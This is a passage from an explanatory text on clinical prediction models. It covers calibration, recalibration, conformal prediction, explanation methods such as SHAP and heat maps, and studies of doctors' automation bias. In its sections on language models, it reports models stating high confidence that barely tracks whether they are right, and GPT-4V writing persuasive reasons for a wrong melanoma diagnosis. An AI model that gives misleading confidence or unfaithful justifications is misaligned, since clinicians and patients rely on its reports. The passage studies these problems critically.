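
A lower Brier score is better, and 0 is perfect. If every patient in the table had their group's average confidence score, the Brier score would be 0.067, compared with 0.21 for a model that gave every patient a confidence score of 0.30. The Brier score depends on ranking, calibration and how common the disease is, so a value means little without something to compare it with.

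### Good ranking, wrong probabilities

The AUC for the ten groups is 0.95. Suppose the hospital now uses the model in the clinic for incidental cysts, where 3% of patients have cancer. If scores are distributed as before among patients with cancer and among those without it, the AUC stays at 0.95, because it doesn't depend on how common the disease is.

The probabilities, however, are now much too high. The average score in the clinic is about 0.117, which means 117 expected cancers per 1,000 patients, but only 30 occur. The Brier score, for which lower is better, drops to 0.043, but giving every patient a score of 0.03 would have achieved 0.029.

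*Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2026) reports a model that ranked people well but was poorly calibrated. The model predicts which people with mild memory and thinking problems will develop Alzheimer's disease. The researchers tested it on people who had joined the study in later years, whose rate of developing the disease differed from the original group's by almost 33 percentage points. The AUC was still 0.85, but the calibration slope was 1.7 (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 2.5), so the scores were too close together.

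A model that ranks patients better is not necessarily better calibrated. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) compared a transformer, the type of network behind Delphi-2M, with two simpler models. The transformer ranked patients better, but after the researchers adjusted the scores of all three models, they were equally well calibrated. Most of the predictions were below 0.2, so there were fewer patients for checking whether the high scores were accurate. A surgeon who sees a score of 0.92 should ask how many patients in the developers' test scored that high.

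### Calibration in Delphi-2M and in surgical models

Shmatko and colleagues checked Delphi-2M's calibration in five-year age brackets, separately for men and women. For each disease, they took the people diagnosed within a bracket and, for everyone else, a random point in their records within the same bracket. They grouped people by predicted rate and compared the predictions with the number of new cases per year. The predicted rates closely matched the observed ones. Using brackets makes the test stricter, because a model that overestimates risk at 55 and underestimates it at 75 could still be right on average across all ages.

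This result applies to UK Biobank, and a model that fits a cohort also reproduces the cohort's gaps, such as the missing deaths before recruitment. The AUC of 0.67 doesn't show whether the predicted rates were correct in Denmark, for the same reason that the AUC of 0.95 doesn't reveal the problem in the cyst clinic.

Many studies of surgical prediction models don't report calibration. Botoncea, Cosma and colleagues (2026), in *Preoperative Prediction of Difficult Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, reviewed 59 publications on predicting which keyhole gallbladder operations will be difficult. Only nine (15%) reported calibration, partly because 45 of the 59 were about simple points scores, which often sort patients into risk groups without giving a probability.

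Other reviews found higher but still low rates of calibration reporting. In *Machine Learning for Predicting Delayed Graft Function and Graft Survival*, a review of kidney transplant models, 70 of 156 reports (45%) assessed calibration, but only 11 gave a slope or intercept. In *Clinical Prediction Models for Prognosis of Colorectal Liver Metastases*, which covers models for bowel cancer that has spread to the liver, 30 of 71 studies did not report calibration and only four gave a slope.

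Studies that use national databases do not always report calibration. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of heart surgery models, lists two large studies that predicted deaths in hospital, both with an AUC of about 0.83. The study of 227,087 patients in a UK national registry reported calibration, but the study of 165,640 patients in a French national database did not.

### From 0.92 to 17%

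The surgeon can convert the 0.92 into a probability for the clinic with the same odds arithmetic that applied to the referral code. In the surgical records, 30% of patients had cancer, so the odds before anyone saw a score were 30 to 70, or 0.43. A calibrated score of 0.92 means odds of 92 to 8, or 11.5. Dividing the second by the first gives the likelihood ratio, the strength of the evidence in the patient's record:

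11.5 / 0.43 ≈ 26.8

In the clinic, 3% of patients have cancer, so the odds start at 3 to 97, or 0.031:

0.031 × 26.8 ≈ 0.83, which is a probability of about 45%

The referral code accounts for a factor of 4 in that likelihood ratio. That factor does not apply at the clinic, where every patient has the code, so the surgeon should take it out:

0.83 / 4 ≈ 0.21, which is a probability of about 17%

So a score of 0.92 corresponds to a risk of about one in six for this patient, almost six times the clinic's average. Whether that justifies an operation depends on the treatment threshold. The risk is lower than the 22% calculated earlier for all flagged patients because the earlier calculation assumed the model would make errors at the same rate in the clinic. Every record there has the referral code, so the model would flag more patients who don't have cancer.

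The 45% figure depends on the assumption that only prevalence differs between the surgical records and the clinic. Patients with cancer would have to be as likely to score 0.92 in one setting as in the other, and so would patients without cancer. This is doubtful, because the cancers in the surgical records may be easier to recognise.

The 17% is also based on the assumption that the code is independent of the other inputs given disease status. This means that among patients with cancer, and separately among those without it, patients with the code otherwise have the same kinds of records as patients without the code. If referred patients also tend to have a code for a scan, for example, the two codes contain some of the same information, and the right factor may not be 4.

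The surgeon should ask the developers how many patients in their calibration records had the referral code. The calculation assumes that, as in the registers, 80% of patients with cancer and 20% of those without had it. But the calibration patients all had an operation, and if a doctor had referred every one of them, the calibration would already account for the code. Dividing by 4 would then correct for it twice, and the right answer would be 45%.

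The clinic's 3% prevalence is also an estimate. The final figure would be 12% if the true prevalence were 2%, and 22% if it were 4%.

### Recalibrating on local patients

A hospital can avoid some of these assumptions by recalibrating the model, which means adjusting its scores to match the outcomes of the hospital's own patients. This doesn't require retraining. The simplest method leaves b at 1 in the equation for the log odds and changes only a, which shifts all the log odds by the same amount.

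If prevalence were the only difference between the surgical records and the clinic, the right value of a would be −2.63, which lowers a score of 0.92 to 45%. But the referral code also adds ln 4, or 1.39, to every clinic patient's log odds. A clinic that estimated a from its own outcomes should therefore get about −4.02, which lowers 0.92 to 17%. The clinic would not need to know that the code was the problem. This correction works only because every patient has the code. If half of them had it, no single value of a would be right for both halves.

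Platt scaling estimates both a and b from local data, so it can also correct scores that are too extreme or too close together. Isotonic regression is more flexible and can fit any pattern in which the risk never falls as the score rises, but it needs far more patients. When researchers tried it with 205 patients in the Alzheimer's study, the slope went from 1.7 to 0.14. The new scores were much too extreme, probably because isotonic regression assigned probabilities close to 0 or 1 to small groups of patients. The Brier score still improved, from 0.140 to 0.120, so anyone who checked only the Brier score would have missed the problem. *Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment* recommends Platt scaling for small samples.

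The few cancers that the surgeon's clinic sees are enough for a rough estimate of a, but probably not for isotonic regression.

### Chance and ignorance

A probability of 45% can be well supported or little better than a guess, depending on how many similar patients it is based on. If 4,500 of 10,000 similar patients had cancer, the true share is almost certainly between 44% and 46%. If 9 of 20 did, the true share could be anywhere from about 26% to 66%.

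Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little data or a poor model, so adding patients or improving the model can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness that remains in the outcome even when the risk is known exactly, as with the toss of a fair coin.

Whether uncertainty counts as chance or as missing information depends on what data the model receives. Two patients with identical diagnosis codes may have different outcomes, and the difference looks random if the model has only the codes. A CT scan might show that one of them has a solid lump in the wall of a cyst. Whether the cyst contains cancer today is strictly not a matter of chance, because the answer is already fixed, even though the surgeon doesn't know it.

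Developers can estimate part of the epistemic uncertainty by training several models on different random samples of the same patients. If five models give the 64-year-old scores between 0.90 and 0.94, the score doesn't depend much on which patients were sampled, whereas a range of 0.50 to 0.99 would mean that it does. Agreement does not prove that the models are right, because all five would have learned to use the referral code.

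### Patients unlike the training data

A model produces a score for any record it receives, even one unlike those it was trained on. Sometimes a simple rule is enough to exclude such cases. UK Biobank has little follow-up data on people aged 80 and over, and Shmatko and colleagues write that Delphi-2M does not model these ages reliably. A hospital should therefore not use its scores for an 85-year-old.

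Software can also compare each new patient with the training data. One method takes the numbers that a late layer of the model produces for the patient and measures how far they are from the numbers for the most similar training patients. If that distance is greater than for, say, 99% of the training patients, the software withholds the score.

The 64-year-old would pass this check, because a record with a pancreatic cyst and a surgical referral is ordinary in the registers. But the clinic's records are unusual as a group. In a group where 30% of patients have cancer, 38% would have the referral code if referrals followed the pattern in the registers, whereas every patient at the clinic has it. The hospital would see this if it compared how common each code is in the registers and at the clinic, even without knowing any outcomes.

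### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single score with a list of possible outcomes and guarantees how often the list will contain the true one. The most common version is split conformal prediction.

1. They train the model on some of the patients and set aside others, whose outcomes they know, as a calibration set.
2. For each patient in the calibration set, they calculate a misfit: 1 minus the probability that the model gave to what actually happened.
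3. They choose how often the list should be right, for example 80% of the time, and sort the misfits from smallest to largest. With n calibration patients, the cut-off is the misfit in position (n + 1) × 0.8, rounded up.
4. For a new patient, they list every outcome whose misfit would be no greater than the cut-off.

Suppose nine calibration patients have misfits of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90. The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the cut-off is the eighth-smallest misfit, 0.60, and the list includes any outcome with a probability of at least 0.40. For a patient with a 92% probability of cancer, the list contains only "cancer". At 17% it contains only "no cancer". At 45% it contains both, so the model cannot rule out either outcome at the 80% level.

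The guarantee holds because a new patient from the same population, ranked by misfit alongside the nine others, is equally likely to take any of the ten positions. The patient therefore has an 80% chance of being in the first eight. This is true even with a poor model, but its lists will contain both outcomes more often.

But the 80% is an average over all patients. A method that listed "no cancer" for everyone at the surgeon's clinic would satisfy even a 95% guarantee, yet it would be wrong for every patient with cancer. Developers can prevent this by calculating separate cut-offs from patients with cancer and patients without it. A useful 95% guarantee then requires at least 19 calibration patients with cancer. Developers could divide the patients further by age or type of cyst, but each group needs enough patients, and no group can consist of the 64-year-old alone.

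Confidence methods are limited by the number of cases available for calibration. *Reliability-Centered Evaluation of Sparse Longitudinal CT Lesion-Size Forecasting with Conformal Interval Calibration* (2026) forecasts the size of tumours and other lesions, so the method gives a range instead of a list. The study required at least five scans of the same lesion, which left 205 lesion histories, 27 of them in the calibration set. With 27 cases, a 95% range must be wide enough to cover the largest error, so one unusual lesion can set the width for everyone.

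The guarantee also requires the new patient to come from the same population as the calibration patients, so it would not hold in the clinic for incidental cysts if the cut-offs were calculated from the surgical records.

### The confidence that language models state

A language model such as ChatGPT can also give a confidence score if the user asks for one. It generates this number as text, just like the answer, so the number may not match the probabilities the model calculated while producing that answer.

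Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, put 2,000 multiple-choice questions from a collection of Indian medical exams to each of six models. They then asked each model to rate the certainty of its answer from 0 to 100. Their main measure was the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers. To calculate it, they grouped the answers by confidence and weighted each group, m, by its size:

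ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |share correctₘ − average confidenceₘ|

The same calculation gives 0.006 for the ten groups of cyst patients. The language models did considerably worse.

| Model | Correct answers | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

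Gemini 2.5 was nearly as accurate as GPT-5 but was overconfident. The expected calibration error (ECE) also varied by specialty. Averaged across the models, it ranged from 0.041 in dermatology to 0.141 in social and preventive medicine. The ECE also counts answers that were right more often than the stated confidence implied, so an ECE of 0.10 doesn't imply at least one confidently wrong answer in ten, although Boie and colleagues interpret it that way.

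A model can have a low ECE and still give confidence scores that don't help a doctor spot wrong answers. A model that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in 12 older models. Across 1,965 questions, including some on general surgery, average confidence was 76.1% for correct answers and 74.4% for wrong ones. The less accurate models also tended to be more confident.

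The probability a model assigns to its answer can be more informative than the confidence it states. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) gave nine models about 2,500 questions from the American medical licensing exam. They recorded each model's stated confidence and the probability it assigned to the letter of its answer. The AUC, which measures how well each separated right answers from wrong ones, was 0.70 for GPT-4o's stated confidence and 0.87 for the letter's probability. For Phi-3-Mini, the weakest model, the figures were 0.51 and 0.71. The letter probabilities were also too high overall, so they would need recalibrating too, and not every company lets users see them.

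The stated number also depends on how the user asks for it. Bentegeac and colleagues asked for one rating from 0 to 100, and every model typically gave 90 or more. Omar and colleagues had the models divide 100% among the possible answers, and GPT-4o's average confidence was 63%, although it answered 74% of the questions correctly. The two studies also used different questions, but a hospital cannot look up a single confidence level for a model that seems overconfident in one study and underconfident in another.

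*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) asked three models to rate their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 5. Across 318 cases, their average ratings for the most likely diagnosis were between 4.1 and 4.2, and hardly changed with how difficult dermatologists had found the case. A clinic that referred patients to a doctor only when the model's confidence was low would therefore miss many of the difficult cases. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, which tested models on explaining radiology results to patients, 88% of the most serious errors came with high confidence.

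*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models detect that they cannot answer a question. It replaced the correct option in 500 medical exam questions with "insufficient information to determine the correct answer". Models varied widely in how often they chose the new option, and some kept picking wrong answers with high confidence. The test is slightly unfair, since a question may contain plenty of information and lack only the right option. A separate test added warnings that clinical details might be missing. GPT-5 still answered 82–84% of the questions correctly and was slightly underconfident.

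The newest models in these exam studies date from 2025, and later ones may be better calibrated. But unlike an exam question, a surgeon's question about a cyst may not have a single correct answer. If a language model wrote the 0.92, the calculation that gave 17% would not apply, because it requires a calibrated score.

### One patient, many frequencies

People have long disagreed about whether a figure like 17% can describe a single patient. The mathematician Richard von Mises defined probability as a frequency in a large class of similar cases, and held that the probability of one person's death has no meaning. On this view, 17% is the share of clinic patients with a score of 0.92 who have cancer, and the 64-year-old either has cancer or does not.

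Every patient belongs to many classes, and the frequency of cancer can differ between them. In the invented case, 3% of all the clinic's patients have cancer, compared with 17% of those with this patient's score. The frequency would be different again among patients with the same score and a cyst of the same size, and among those who also have a relative with pancreatic cancer. All of these figures can be correct at once. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who also defined probability as a frequency, proposed using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. But narrower classes contain fewer patients, and two equally narrow classes can give different frequencies.

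Others, such as the statistician Bruno de Finetti, defined probability as a degree of belief, which can apply to a single event. By this definition, a surgeon can literally mean that this patient has a 17% chance of cancer. But someone must still choose which class of patients to use, because a reasonable belief about the cyst has to come largely from what happened to other patients.

Calibration does not show which probability is right for a particular patient. If 3% of a clinic's patients have the outcome, a model that gives every patient 3% is calibrated, but a model that gives one of them 17% could be calibrated too. The three models in *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* were equally well calibrated but did not rank patients equally well, so they must have given some patients different probabilities.

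For the surgeon, which patients the 64-year-old is compared with matters more than how probability is defined. If 100 patients at the clinic have a score of 0.92 and the assumptions hold, about 17 will have cancer under either definition. The model uses only codes, but the surgeon also has the scan. A solid lump in the cyst wall, or a small cyst with a thin wall and a normal duct, would put the 64-year-old in a narrower group, where the share with cancer could be far from 17%.

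## What an explanation shows, and whether it helps clinicians

The scan shows the surgeon details of the cyst that the model never had, but not how the model arrived at 0.92. To learn that, the surgeon needs an explanation, which is information about why a model gave a particular output for a particular patient. Developers can produce several kinds of explanation, each suited to a different question.

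### Models simple enough to read

Some models need no separate explanation because a person can read how they work. Suppose the surgeon's model were a logistic regression that used only two codes, one for referral to a surgeon and one for newly diagnosed diabetes, which can be an early sign of pancreatic cancer:

ln(odds of cancer) = −2.69 + 2.77 × referral + 2.36 × diabetes

Each of the two codes counts as 1 if it is in the record and 0 if it isn't, so the model can produce only four scores. The 64-year-old has both codes, so the sum is 2.44, which gives odds of 11.5 and a score of 0.92.

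| | Diabetes code | No diabetes code |
|---|---|---|
| Referral code | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| No referral code | 0.42 | 0.06 |

The formula shows the model's entire calculation for every score. A surgeon who read it would see that the referral counts for more than the diabetes, and would know to discount the referral because everyone at the clinic has one.

The weights are easy to misread as facts about the disease. In the pneumonia models, asthma had a weight that lowered the predicted risk because asthmatic patients had received intensive care. A weight also depends on which other inputs the model has. If the records included a code for a visit to the surgical clinic, training might split the referral code's weight between the two codes, and each would look unimportant. A formula with a thousand weights is also too long to read in practice.

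### SHAP values

For models that people can't interpret, the most common explanation of a single score is a set of SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) values. They give each input a share of the difference between the patient's score and the average score of a reference group, using a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members.

The software starts from the average and reveals the patient's inputs one at a time, recording how much the score changes at each step. Because the change can depend on what came before, it averages over every possible order. For input i out of n inputs, the SHAP value is

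φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. v(S) is the average score when the inputs in S have this patient's values and the rest take the values of patients in the reference group. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs there are two orders, so each has a weight of one half.

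If the four combinations of codes are equally common in a reference group from the registers, the average score is 0.48. When the software fixes only the referral code, it averages the two scores in the top row and gets 0.72. When it fixes only the diabetes code, it averages the two in the left column and gets 0.67.

φ(referral) = ½ (0.72 − 0.48) + ½ (0.92 − 0.67) = 0.245

φ(diabetes) = ½ (0.67 − 0.48) + ½ (0.92 − 0.72) = 0.195

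The two values add up to 0.44, the gap between the patient's 0.92 and the average of 0.48. The surgeon would see that more than half of the gap comes from the referral.

Now suppose the hospital uses its own clinic as the reference group. Every patient there has the referral code, and we assume half also have the diabetes code. The average is then 0.72, and fixing the referral code doesn't change it because every patient already has that code.

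φ(referral) = ½ (0.72 − 0.72) + ½ (0.92 − 0.92) = 0

φ(diabetes) = ½ (0.92 − 0.72) + ½ (0.92 − 0.72) = 0.20

The referral no longer appears in the explanation, although the model is the same and the referral code still raises every score in the clinic. Both calculations are correct, but the first explains why the patient scores higher than people in the registers, and the second why the patient scores higher than others at the clinic. A surgeon checking whether the model relies on a shortcut needs the first, while one comparing two patients in the waiting room needs the second. If a bar chart of SHAP values doesn't name the reference group, the surgeon has to guess which comparison it shows.

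A thousand inputs can be ordered in far too many ways to try them all, so software uses a sample of the orders. A related method, LIME, makes small changes to the patient's record and fits a simple model to the resulting scores. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* notes that such explanations are approximations and can be unstable. The review also lists inputs that SHAP has picked out in models of heart surgery, including urine output during the operation, the need for transfusion and time on a ventilator. These may well explain a predicted death, but a surgeon deciding whether to operate doesn't have them yet.

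Other methods describe what would change an output or keep it the same. A counterfactual explanation gives a change that would alter the output, such as removing the referral code, which would make the score 0.42. An "anchor" is a short rule that, when met, nearly always leads to the same output. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) showed 15 German cardiovascular professionals SHAP values, counterfactuals and anchors for the same heart failure patient. Most preferred SHAP, largely for its clear graphics. The participants found anchors superficial and liked counterfactuals because they suggest something to do. Acting on those suggestions can be dangerous, because deleting a referral lowers the score without making the patient any safer.

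Preferences like these are weak evidence that an explanation works. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports an experiment on prescribing for sepsis in which doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness did not correlate with how closely they followed the AI.

### What SHAP showed about Delphi-2M

Shmatko and colleagues used SHAP to examine Delphi-2M. In one example, a person was diagnosed with pancreatic cancer at 68. Just before that diagnosis, earlier digestive tract diagnoses had raised the predicted rate of pancreatic cancer 19-fold. Once the cancer was in the record, it raised the predicted rate of death almost ten thousandfold.

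Delphi-2M's rates are exponentials, so the contributions of different diagnoses multiply rather than add. Three diagnoses that multiplied the rate by 2, 2.5 and 3.8 would together multiply it by 19. This factor is relative, so it can sound more alarming than the actual risk is. If the usual risk at the patient's age were 1 in 2,000 a year, a factor of 19 would raise it to just under 1%.

The team warns against reading Delphi-2M's associations as causes, and that warning applies to this 19-fold increase. A digestive complaint shortly before a cancer diagnosis may be an early symptom of the tumour, or something a doctor found while investigating the tumour. In either case, treating the complaint would not treat the cancer.

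Their wider analysis, of 100,639 people, gives two more reasons for caution. Two diseases often influenced each other about equally, which the researchers attribute to the model placing diagnoses that occur together close to each other. Causal effects aren't usually equally strong in both directions. Diseases also had more influence on others from the same type of record, such as hospital data, and at least some of that reflects gaps in UK Biobank. SHAP's results are accurate here, because the model does use those gaps. A developer could learn a lot from them, but a doctor who saw only one patient's SHAP chart would probably mistake the bars for medical risk factors.

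Some of the patterns match what conventional statistics show. In both the model and a standard survival analysis, septicaemia raises the risk of death only briefly, while most cancers raise it for years.

The cyst code on the 64-year-old's record is in the same ICD-10 chapter as those digestive diagnoses. A SHAP analysis might therefore mainly show the surgeon that a pancreatic cyst raises the predicted risk of pancreatic cancer.

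### Heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of an image that contributed most to a prediction. Grad-CAM, a common version, estimates how much each feature in a late layer of the network raises the score for the diagnosis, then colours the regions where the influential features are strong.

A heat map shows which part of an image influenced the model, but not what the model picked up on there. A bright patch over the lung could reflect fluid, a tube or a difference in exposure, and a doctor will tend to assume whichever makes medical sense. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review, warns that a plausible heat map does not establish that the model's reasoning was sound. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), which compares heat maps with written explanations, notes that heat maps are the usual form of explanation in medical imaging and that few studies have tested such methods with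 people, some with disappointing results.

The surgeon's model uses only codes, so it can't produce a heat map of a scan. If the hospital's software displayed the 0.92 beside the patient's CT scan with the cyst highlighted, the highlighting would have to come from a different model.

### Similar past cases

Software can also search for earlier patients who resemble the new one. This appeals to doctors because it is close to how they think and requires no mathematics to understand. Its weakness is how the software chooses the cases.

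*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on skin diagnosis that included this kind of explanation. The software retrieved similar images that had the same label as the prediction. If the model misclassified a harmless mole as a melanoma, the user saw only melanomas and no images that could count against the prediction.

Showing the nearest cases whatever their outcome would be more informative. If 9 of the 20 most similar cyst patients had cancer, the surgeon would at least see the other 11. But someone still has to define "similar". A search based on the model's internal features would favour patients with a referral code and ignore the size of the cyst, which the model doesn't have.

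### Reasons written by a language model

Written reasons are the easiest kind of explanation to read, but they can also have the least to do with how the model reached its output. In the skin experiments, one model made the diagnosis, and a second, GPT-4V, received its output and wrote the reasons. GPT-4V could describe image features that fitted the diagnosis, but it had no access to the first model's calculation.

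In one case, the first model mistook an unusual but benign mole for a melanoma. GPT-4V then matched the mole to the textbook criteria for melanoma, writing that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V rarely invented signs. More often, it cited criteria that the image met only partly or unclearly, an error that is harder to catch.

A language model that explains its own answer isn't necessarily more reliable, because it generates the reasons as text, just as it generates a confidence score. Given the 64-year-old's record and the words "resection recommended", a language model could easily write a sensible paragraph about age, diabetes and the danger of pancreatic cysts without mentioning the referral code.

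### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Faithfulness is how well an explanation describes what determined the model's output. It is separate from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation sounds to a doctor. The paragraph about the 64-year-old would be highly plausible but largely unfaithful.

The most direct test of an explanation is to remove what it ranks as most important and check whether the score changes more than it does after a random removal. In the two-code model, deleting the referral code lowers the score from 0.92 to 0.42, so an explanation that omits the referral has missed something that decides the result. The test has the weakness discussed earlier, since a missing code is itself evidence and a record with parts removed may be unlike anything in the training data.

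Researchers can also replace the model's trained parameters with random numbers. A heat map that looks much the same afterwards can't have depended on what the model had learned, and may only be tracing edges in the image. Another test is to plant a shortcut in the training data, train a model on it, and check whether the explanation reveals the shortcut. To test written reasons, researchers can change one fact in the record and check whether the text changes along with the score, because text that stays the same when the score halves does not explain the score.

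Even a faithful explanation helps only if it reaches someone who can use it. People usually hope that a doctor who sees a model relying on something irrelevant will overrule the model.

### A biased model and its heat maps

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested that hope in an experiment, published in 2023, with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. The participants read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. Some of the AI predictions they were shown came from a reasonably accurate model, and others came from models the researchers had deliberately biased, for instance to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the participants also saw heat maps.

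| | Change in accuracy from a baseline of 73% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the biased models' heat maps revealed the problem by highlighting irrelevant features outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Participants who saw them still did much worse than with no AI. The heat maps recovered about 2 points of the loss (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the true effect could be a modest benefit or none.

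Jabbour's own interpretation was that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means as well as the explanation itself. A yellow patch on a collarbone is a clue only to someone who knows that bone density varies with age and that a network can use it as a proxy for age. The models were older and cruder than current ones, but this difficulty depends more on what the clinician knows than on the model.

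### Four kinds of explanation for skin conditions

Xu and colleagues ran larger experiments comparing more kinds of explanation, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. In the first, 623 people without medical training each judged whether the moles in 12 images were melanomas. The AI classified 10 of the 12 images correctly. Each participant saw either its prediction and confidence alone, or both with a heat map, similar cases or reasons written by GPT-4V. On average, AI assistance raised accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%.

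| What participants saw | Change overall | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +4.8 points | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar cases | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With written reasons | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written reasons gave the best results overall but also did the most harm when the AI was wrong, in both cases because people followed the AI more often. The overall gain therefore depends on how often the AI was right. If people had reacted in the same way to a worse model, written reasons would have made them less accurate than they were on their own once the AI's accuracy fell below about 61%, and would have lost their advantage over the bare prediction below about 58%. Participants also trusted written reasons more than heat maps or similar cases when dermatologists had rated the explanations as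 poor.

The second experiment gave 153 primary care doctors the harder task of naming the condition in an image, with 34 conditions possible. Without help, they were right only 11.5% of the time. AI raised their accuracy by about 21 percentage points. The prediction alone helped the most, and written reasons helped the least, with a gain of 17.7 points.

In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone. In this sample, they scored 8.1 points lower with written reasons, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −20.7 to 4.4). The results are compatible with written reasons making no difference, or even helping slightly.

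Xu and colleagues also conclude that the doctors were resilient, because wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy. But doctors who get about one image in nine right have few correct answers to lose, so their accuracy could not have fallen far even if they had followed the AI every time. A comparison with 320 medical students is better evidence of resilience. The students did the same task and were more likely than the doctors to be "deferential", meaning that they were right only when the AI was right. However, a doctor who ignored the AI but didn't recognise the two or three conditions it got wrong would also count as deferential.

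The doctors' confidence did match their accuracy better when they had written reasons (a correlation of 0.49, against 0.08 without AI). This could matter in practice even if their first answers are no better, because a doctor who knows when to be unsure can ask a colleague.

### Advice that is wrong on purpose

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers measure it by deliberately giving doctors wrong advice.

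The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones, even though they could all see the images themselves.

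Training in AI doesn't seem to be enough either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial from 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan worked through six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the other group, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. That difference is averaged over all six cases, so if the two groups did equally well on the three with unaltered advice, the errors lowered scores by an average of about 28 points on the other three.

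*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint, is a follow-up that tested a way to reduce doctors' over-reliance on AI, with 72 doctors and ChatGPT-5.1. It again used six cases, three of them with deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three language models from different families. The second group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

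The traffic light shows the doctor which answers to check but doesn't explain them. Such a warning may be more useful than reasons for a wrong answer. But it depended on the other models detecting the errors, and an error that someone inserted into good advice is probably easier to detect than one that all the models share. The trial also can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general accuracy figure.

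In *Do as AI say*, doctors often failed to reject a wrong diagnosis, whether they were told it came from an AI or from a colleague. Any recommendation, including a referring doctor's, is therefore likely to influence the surgeon somewhat.

### Whether the doctor or the AI goes first

The evidence that doctors are less swayed by an AI's suggestion if they form their own opinion first is weaker than one might expect.

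Xu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to answer either before or after seeing the AI's suggestion. The order made almost no difference to final accuracy, for doctors or the public. Seeing the suggestion first seemed to make people more deferential, most of all doctors who received written reasons, among whom the deferential share was 19 points higher. The 2025 preprint's summary says that seeing the AI first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong. The published abstract, which Stanford University lists, says only that it "may lead to stronger anchoring bias".

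In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether doctors do better when they see an AI's analysis before or after giving their own. Seventy American doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, worked on written cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a colleague. It analysed the case, listed where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor, and criticised each proposed diagnosis. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%. The difference was not significant, but the trial was too small to reliably detect a gap of less than about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for the patient, the group that saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

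Doctors using conventional resources alone scored 75%. This was the second group's score before they consulted the AI, so part of their improvement may come from taking a second look at the case. The AI on its own averaged 87%, slightly but not significantly higher than either group of doctors using it.

This trial contained no planted errors, so it shows how well doctors adopted mostly good advice, not how well they resisted bad advice. An order that makes doctors more receptive to advice should raise scores in a trial like this one and lower them in a trial with planted errors. Even in this trial, 12 answers on diagnosis and next steps got worse after the doctor consulted the AI, while 52 got better.

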